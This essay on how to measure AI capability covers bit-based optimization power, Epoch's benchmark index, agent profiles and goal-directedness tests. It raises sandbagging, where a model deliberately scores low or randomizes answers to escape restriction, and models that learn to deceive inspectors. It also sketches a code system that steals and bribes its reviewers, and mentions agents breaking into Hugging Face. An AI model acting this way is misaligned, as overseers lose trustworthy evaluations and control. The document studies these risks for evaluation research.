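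Such a system could also have a reason to do worse than it can. Suppose a developer restricts any model that does well on a test of hacking skills. A model that recognises the test could deliberately score low to avoid the restriction, and its optimization power on the test would then understate its hacking skills.

Deliberate failure is sometimes easy to notice. If a test has 20 questions with four options each, someone who guesses gets five right on average. The chance of getting all 20 wrong by guessing is 0.3%, about the same as the chance of getting at least 11 right. A system that gets everything wrong almost certainly knows many of the answers. It scores 0 bits for answering correctly and more than 8 bits for answering incorrectly.

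A more careful system would choose its answers at random and look exactly like one that knows nothing. A test result can therefore set a lower limit on a system's strength, but not an upper one. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that a machine with little ability to steer the future can do little harm. He may be right about weak machines, but a low score doesn't prove that a machine is weak.

Shah and colleagues suggest examining what the network computes, so that developers can select models that give good answers for good reasons. If hiding unwanted behaviour requires information that the behaviour is unwanted, the network should contain that information. They add that training against such inspections could produce a model that also deceives the inspectors.

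### Guessing the goal from behaviour

Inferring a system's goal from its behavior and then scoring the system on that goal is circular. Suppose an agent in a 16-spot maze gets stuck in the top corner. The goal that best explains this is "reach the top corner", for which the agent scores 4 bits. An agent that finds the door also scores 4 bits, for the goal "reach the door". Any agent that always ends up at the same spot gets the maximum score, so the score no longer distinguishes skill from failure.

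Hubinger and colleagues use "behavioural objective" for the goal that a system's behaviour appears to serve, and "mesa-objective" for the goal that a mesa-optimizer actually uses to compare options. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, because its behaviour can be described as serving the goal of doing whatever it does. A fair score has to exclude goals like that, and Kosoy's correction for the length of the goal excludes some of them.

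We can also infer the goal from some runs and score the system on others. If we start the stuck agent elsewhere, it will probably get stuck elsewhere, so "reach the top corner" no longer fits. This avoids the circularity, but it exposes a wrongly inferred goal only if the new runs include a case where the real goal leads to different behavior. If the doors are red in every maze, an agent that seeks red things will still seem to seek doors.

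According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), identifying a goal from behaviour with certainty requires an observer who sees everything relevant and can design new environments, and an agent that pursues its goal perfectly in all of them. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. If these conditions held, a few well-chosen tests would be enough. With 1,000 candidate goals and tests that each rule out half of those remaining, ten tests would find the right one. The hard part is listing the candidates. Shah and colleagues note that training always holds many things fixed that nobody thinks to vary. For example, an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic might have learned to book restaurants for a user's meetings, whether or not she wants to eat out.

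A system may not have a single goal to find, either. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how promising each situation was. The critic gave its highest values to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The agent fails if we score it for reaching the wall and staying there, but succeeds if we score it for moving right. For agents that follow instructions, MacDermott and colleagues say that a measure must also include the instruction, since a goal inferred under one instruction may not hold under another.

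### Strength as a multiplier

Someone who defends a single score could accept all this and reply that strength still matters, because it multiplies the effect of whatever goal the system learned. Sohl-Dickstein similarly proposes that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises from 100 to 300 while the fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.5, effective capability still rises from 80 to 150. A system can therefore be less coherent than its predecessor and also more dangerous.

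We can work out the multiplication exactly in a simple case. Suppose a system uses best-of-n to pick the option that is best for its learned goal. Each option's value for that goal and its value to people follow bell curves with correlation r. The chosen option's average value to people is then r times its average value for the learned goal. The table gives this average value to people in standard deviations, where 0 is the value of an average option.

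| Options drawn | r = 0.8 | r = 0 | r = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 1,024 | 2.6 | 0 | −2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9 | 0 | −3.9 |

Strength does act as a multiplier here, but it multiplies r, which the score doesn't include. The same million draws can help people, harm them or make no difference, depending on r. The multiplier also grows more slowly than the number of bits. Going from 1,024 draws to a million raises the selection from about 10 bits to about 20, but makes the effect only 50% larger.

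The calculation assumes that strength carries over to new situations, but it didn't for the agent with the upside-down view. The agents in CoinRun and the sphere game were worrying because they kept their skills after the change.

It also assumes that r stays the same as strength grows, but greater strength can change r. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that earned reward for chopping down trees in a small world where trees grow back more slowly when fewer are left. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more. Once it became competent, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. Chopping as fast as possible was a good stand-in for the intended goal only while the agent was bad at chopping.

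They also imagine a programming system that has learned to want people to accept its code, while its designers want useful code. As long as writing useful code is the best way to get it accepted, both goals lead to the same behavior, and each improvement in the system benefits its users. Once the system can steal money and bribe its reviewers, the same goal leads it to do that instead.

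## Should one number be replaced by several?

Strength, generality, reach, horizon and the learned goal all affect how dangerous a system is, so reporting them separately seems natural. A single number could still be useful because these properties may not vary independently. If a system that is good at one task is usually good at the others, one score would predict most of what several scores would.

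### Test scores rise together

Benchmarks are standard sets of test problems for AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 of them rank models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Another passage on the same page gives these two figures the other way round, which is probably a slip.)

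Because of this agreement, Epoch AI combines benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it uses 41 of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects the number to test results:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, or how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Since every benchmark is on the same scale, we can compare two models that never took the same test.

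Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary in the same way as a utility function's. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so we can compare only the gaps between models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how much such a number predicts. They fitted an early version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On average, it accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. It also predicted METR's time horizons. A formula fitted to about 60% of the models explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

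There is also a theoretical reason to expect strength and generality to go together. In the earlier example of a plan with five steps, each step needs a different skill and succeeds by chance one time in 1,024. A random attempt completes the whole plan with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so a system that always completes it scores 50 bits, which requires being good at all five skills. A high score on a goal like this is evidence of generality, unlike a high score at chess, which requires only skill at chess.

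### What the index leaves out

Benchmarks agree partly because models improve over time. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Epoch AI similarly warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark, while those released within a short period might not.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for variation in benchmark scores that general capability doesn't explain. The method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The largest component gives similar, positive weights to many benchmarks and accounts for about half of the variance. The second is only "borderline significant" compared with what random data would produce, and the rest are small enough to be noise.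 Epoch AI doesn't give a percentage for the second component, and Ho and colleagues, who cite this analysis, say only that the first two together explain most of the variance.

Models with a high value on the smaller component do well on tasks that involve operating a computer and badly on video and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, which explains the name "Claudiness". These figures are approximate, because many models hadn't taken every test and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the most similar models. This may have made the general component look larger than it is. The analysis also predates the models of 2026.

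Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

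In a deep world, a high score on harmless tests would be a sign of dangerous skills that nobody had tested, and developers couldn't improve the useful skills without improving the dangerous ones too. In a contingent world, scores on harmless tests are linked to dangerous skills only while developers keep investing in the same mixture of skills. A developer who trained a small model intensively to attack computers would break that link. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very capable in its own domain.

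The general index would be a poor guide to such a model anyway, because it contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026) sorts the index's benchmarks into coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and calculates a separate score from them. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has a cyber score but no general one.

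Even this narrower score combines different abilities. Epoch AI points out that an attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then build an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Most available benchmarks test exploits. Suppose one model finds 10% of weaknesses and exploits 90% of those it finds, while another finds 50% and exploits 50% of those. The first completes 9% of attacks and the second 25%, but the average of the two abilities is 50% for both models, and the first would score higher on a benchmark of exploits.

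So a single number has weights too, although they are easy to overlook. They depend partly on which tests people happened to write. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same.

### Three proposals for a profile

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks whether AI systems could permanently disempower humanity, and considers only systems with three properties. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it pursues objectives by making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model represents with reasonable accuracy what the system could achieve by gaining power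 over people.

Carlsmith says in a footnote that by "intelligence" he means abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, not optimization power. He grants that these abilities are distinct, but argues that we can still call one thing more intelligent than another, much as we can prefer a mansion to a shack although houses differ in many ways. That is a fair defence of a single ranking when the gap is large, but it doesn't help us choose between two similar houses when one has a better roof and the other has better wiring.

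*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four features that make a system more agentic, especially in combination. They are the degree to which it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so (underspecification), affects the world without a human in between (directness of impact), acts as if designed to achieve a measurable objective (goal-directedness), and makes decisions that depend on each other over time (long-term planning).

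Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. Someone who uses a search engine has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the text, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. They distinguish agency from autonomy, because many factory robots work without an operator for long periods but affect only the product in front of them.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents by their autonomy, efficacy (the ability to perceive and affect the environment), goal complexity and generality. It grades the first three from 0 to 5. An agent with an autonomy of 0 can act only as its user dictates, and one with an autonomy of 5 needs no oversight for any task. The lowest level of goal complexity that counts as agency is pursuing one goal fairly directly. At the highest level, an agent can generate its own goals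 and interpret vague ones.

| Question about the system | Carlsmith | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well does it perform? | Advanced capability | – | Goal complexity, in part |
| How much does it do without guidance? | – | Underspecification, directness of impact | Autonomy |
| What can it affect? | Advanced capability, in part | Directness of impact, in part | Efficacy |
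| Does it pursue goals? | Agentic planning | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity |
| Does it make long plans? | Agentic planning, with no set length | Long-term planning | Goal complexity |
| In how many areas does it work? | – | – | Generality |
| Does it understand what power is for? | Strategic awareness | – | – |
| Are its goals acceptable? | – | – | – |

The last row is empty because the profiles describe how a system pursues goals, and a system at any level can have learned the wrong goal. Carlsmith covers this problem in a separate step of his argument, where he asks how hard it will be to build systems that have these three properties but don't seek power in unintended ways.

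Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles do address one problem with the single score. They point out that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. The AI on an unconnected disk, for example, would have an efficacy of 0 until someone connected it. They also mention empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Unlike optimization power, empowerment can be calculated without knowing the agent's goal, so it may help measure reach.

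### Using a capability and having it

A model may do badly on a task because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't apply the skill. MacDermott and colleagues' score doesn't distinguish these cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measure it with

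GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the average result the model would get if it used its capabilities fully. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its capabilities, 0 means it did no better than random, and a negative score means it did worse than random.

Suppose a model has to stack two of five blocks into the tallest possible tower, and each block is equally likely to have any height between 5 and 10 cm. A random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair 17.5 cm. If a model measures so badly that it could average at most 16 cm, and it does, its goal-directedness is 1. If another model could average 17 cm but also averages 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5, even though the two models are equally strong judged only by their towers.

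Everitt and colleagues gave language models this tower task. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. To estimate R_c, they first asked each model only to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. In a harder task, the models had to build two towers of nearly equal height while the program changed a fifth of their actions at random and sometimes interrupted the models with excerpts from Wikipedia.

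The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Most of them didn't use their capabilities fully. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but then took only one per block. GPT-4o could build a specified set of towers almost perfectly, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan the towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their capabilities fully.

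The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues knocked a tower down to see whether the model would rebuild it. This suggests goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" did improve its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

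These results are a good reason to measure goal-directedness separately, since two models with the same skills may differ in how persistently they apply them. Everitt and colleagues consider excessive goal-directedness a precondition for a system to use unethical means for a long-term goal. But the method depends on the estimate of R_c, which assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that was equally careless on both, or deliberately hid the same share of its ability on both, would score 1. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. A model trained to give short answers might skip measurements for that reason, and so successfully pursue a different goal.

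Examining a model's internals can help tell such cases apart. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes how GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, navigated small mazes. It made more wrong moves in larger and more cluttered mazes, which probably reflects limited skill. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a maze contained a key that had no use, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key.

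The researchers also trained separate programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. If a model moves toward the wrong place because its map puts the goal there, the fault is in the map rather than in its pursuit of the goal. Results alone wouldn't show which was at fault.

### Thresholds by domain

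Developers' safety rules already use several numbers. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model crosses one threshold, OpenAI has to strengthen the safeguards for that risk, however weak the model is in the other domains. A general score would let weakness in one domain offset strength in another.

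General scores are still useful for tracking the speed of progress. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* report that Anthropic used a version of Epoch AI's method for this purpose when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its own safety policy. When Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with realistic amounts of noise, it detected a sudden doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the speed had not changed, so they recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

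Evaluators also distinguish capability (what a model can do if it tries) from propensity (what it tends to do). The agents that broke into Hugging Face had the skill to attack a company, but a test of that skill wouldn't have shown whether they would use it outside their task. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for people who write safety standards, has separate entries for goal-directedness, deception, situational awareness, self-proliferation and persuasion. The entry on goal-directedness includes specification gaming, in which a system completes a task in a way its user didn't want.

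Outsiders often lack the information to fill in a profile. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which uses Chan and colleagues' four features as its working description of agentic systems, found that only 19.4% of the systems it covers had a published safety policy and fewer than 10% had reports of external safety evaluations.

### What a profile costs

A profile requires more judgement than a score, and the final level can hide errors in that judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel determine an agent's efficacy from a grid of its impact on its environment against the type of environment, which can be simulated, mediated by people or physical. Except for agents that can only observe, each step along either side of the grid adds one level. An agent with complete control of a simulated world and one with limited control in the physical world therefore both get level 3. These agents seem unlikely to be equally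 risky, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the weights may need to change.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face don't fit well into any of the three types. They acted outside a simulation, didn't need people to carry out their actions, and didn't handle physical objects. The same behaviour would get different levels depending on whether an evaluator classed the agents as mediated or physical.

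Someone also has to combine the dimensions to decide which of two systems needs more safeguards. Suppose one system has levels of 5 for autonomy, 0 for efficacy and 5 for goal complexity, and another has 3 for each. Adding the levels puts the first system ahead by 10 to 9, while multiplying them puts the second ahead by 27 to 0. Multiplication seems right if we worry about what a system will do by itself, since a system is harmless as long as it can't affect anything. It seems wrong for misuse, because a system with no autonomy can still give a criminal excellent instructions. But the levels are only ranks, so neither the sum nor the product has a clear meaning.

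It is also uncertain whether these are the right dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel took theirs from what seven definitions of an AI agent have in common, which is a sensible way to describe agents but doesn't show which properties cause harm. Statistical methods haven't settled the matter either. One study of the basic abilities behind language models' scores found three, and another found only one. Researchers could test a profile by scoring many systems in advance and checking whether it predicts accidents better than a general index does, but serious incidents are still too few and too varied for a convincing test.

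Until someone can run that test, I would examine any system with a high general score in every dangerous domain, including those its developers didn't train it for. I wouldn't skip the examination just because a system's score is low.
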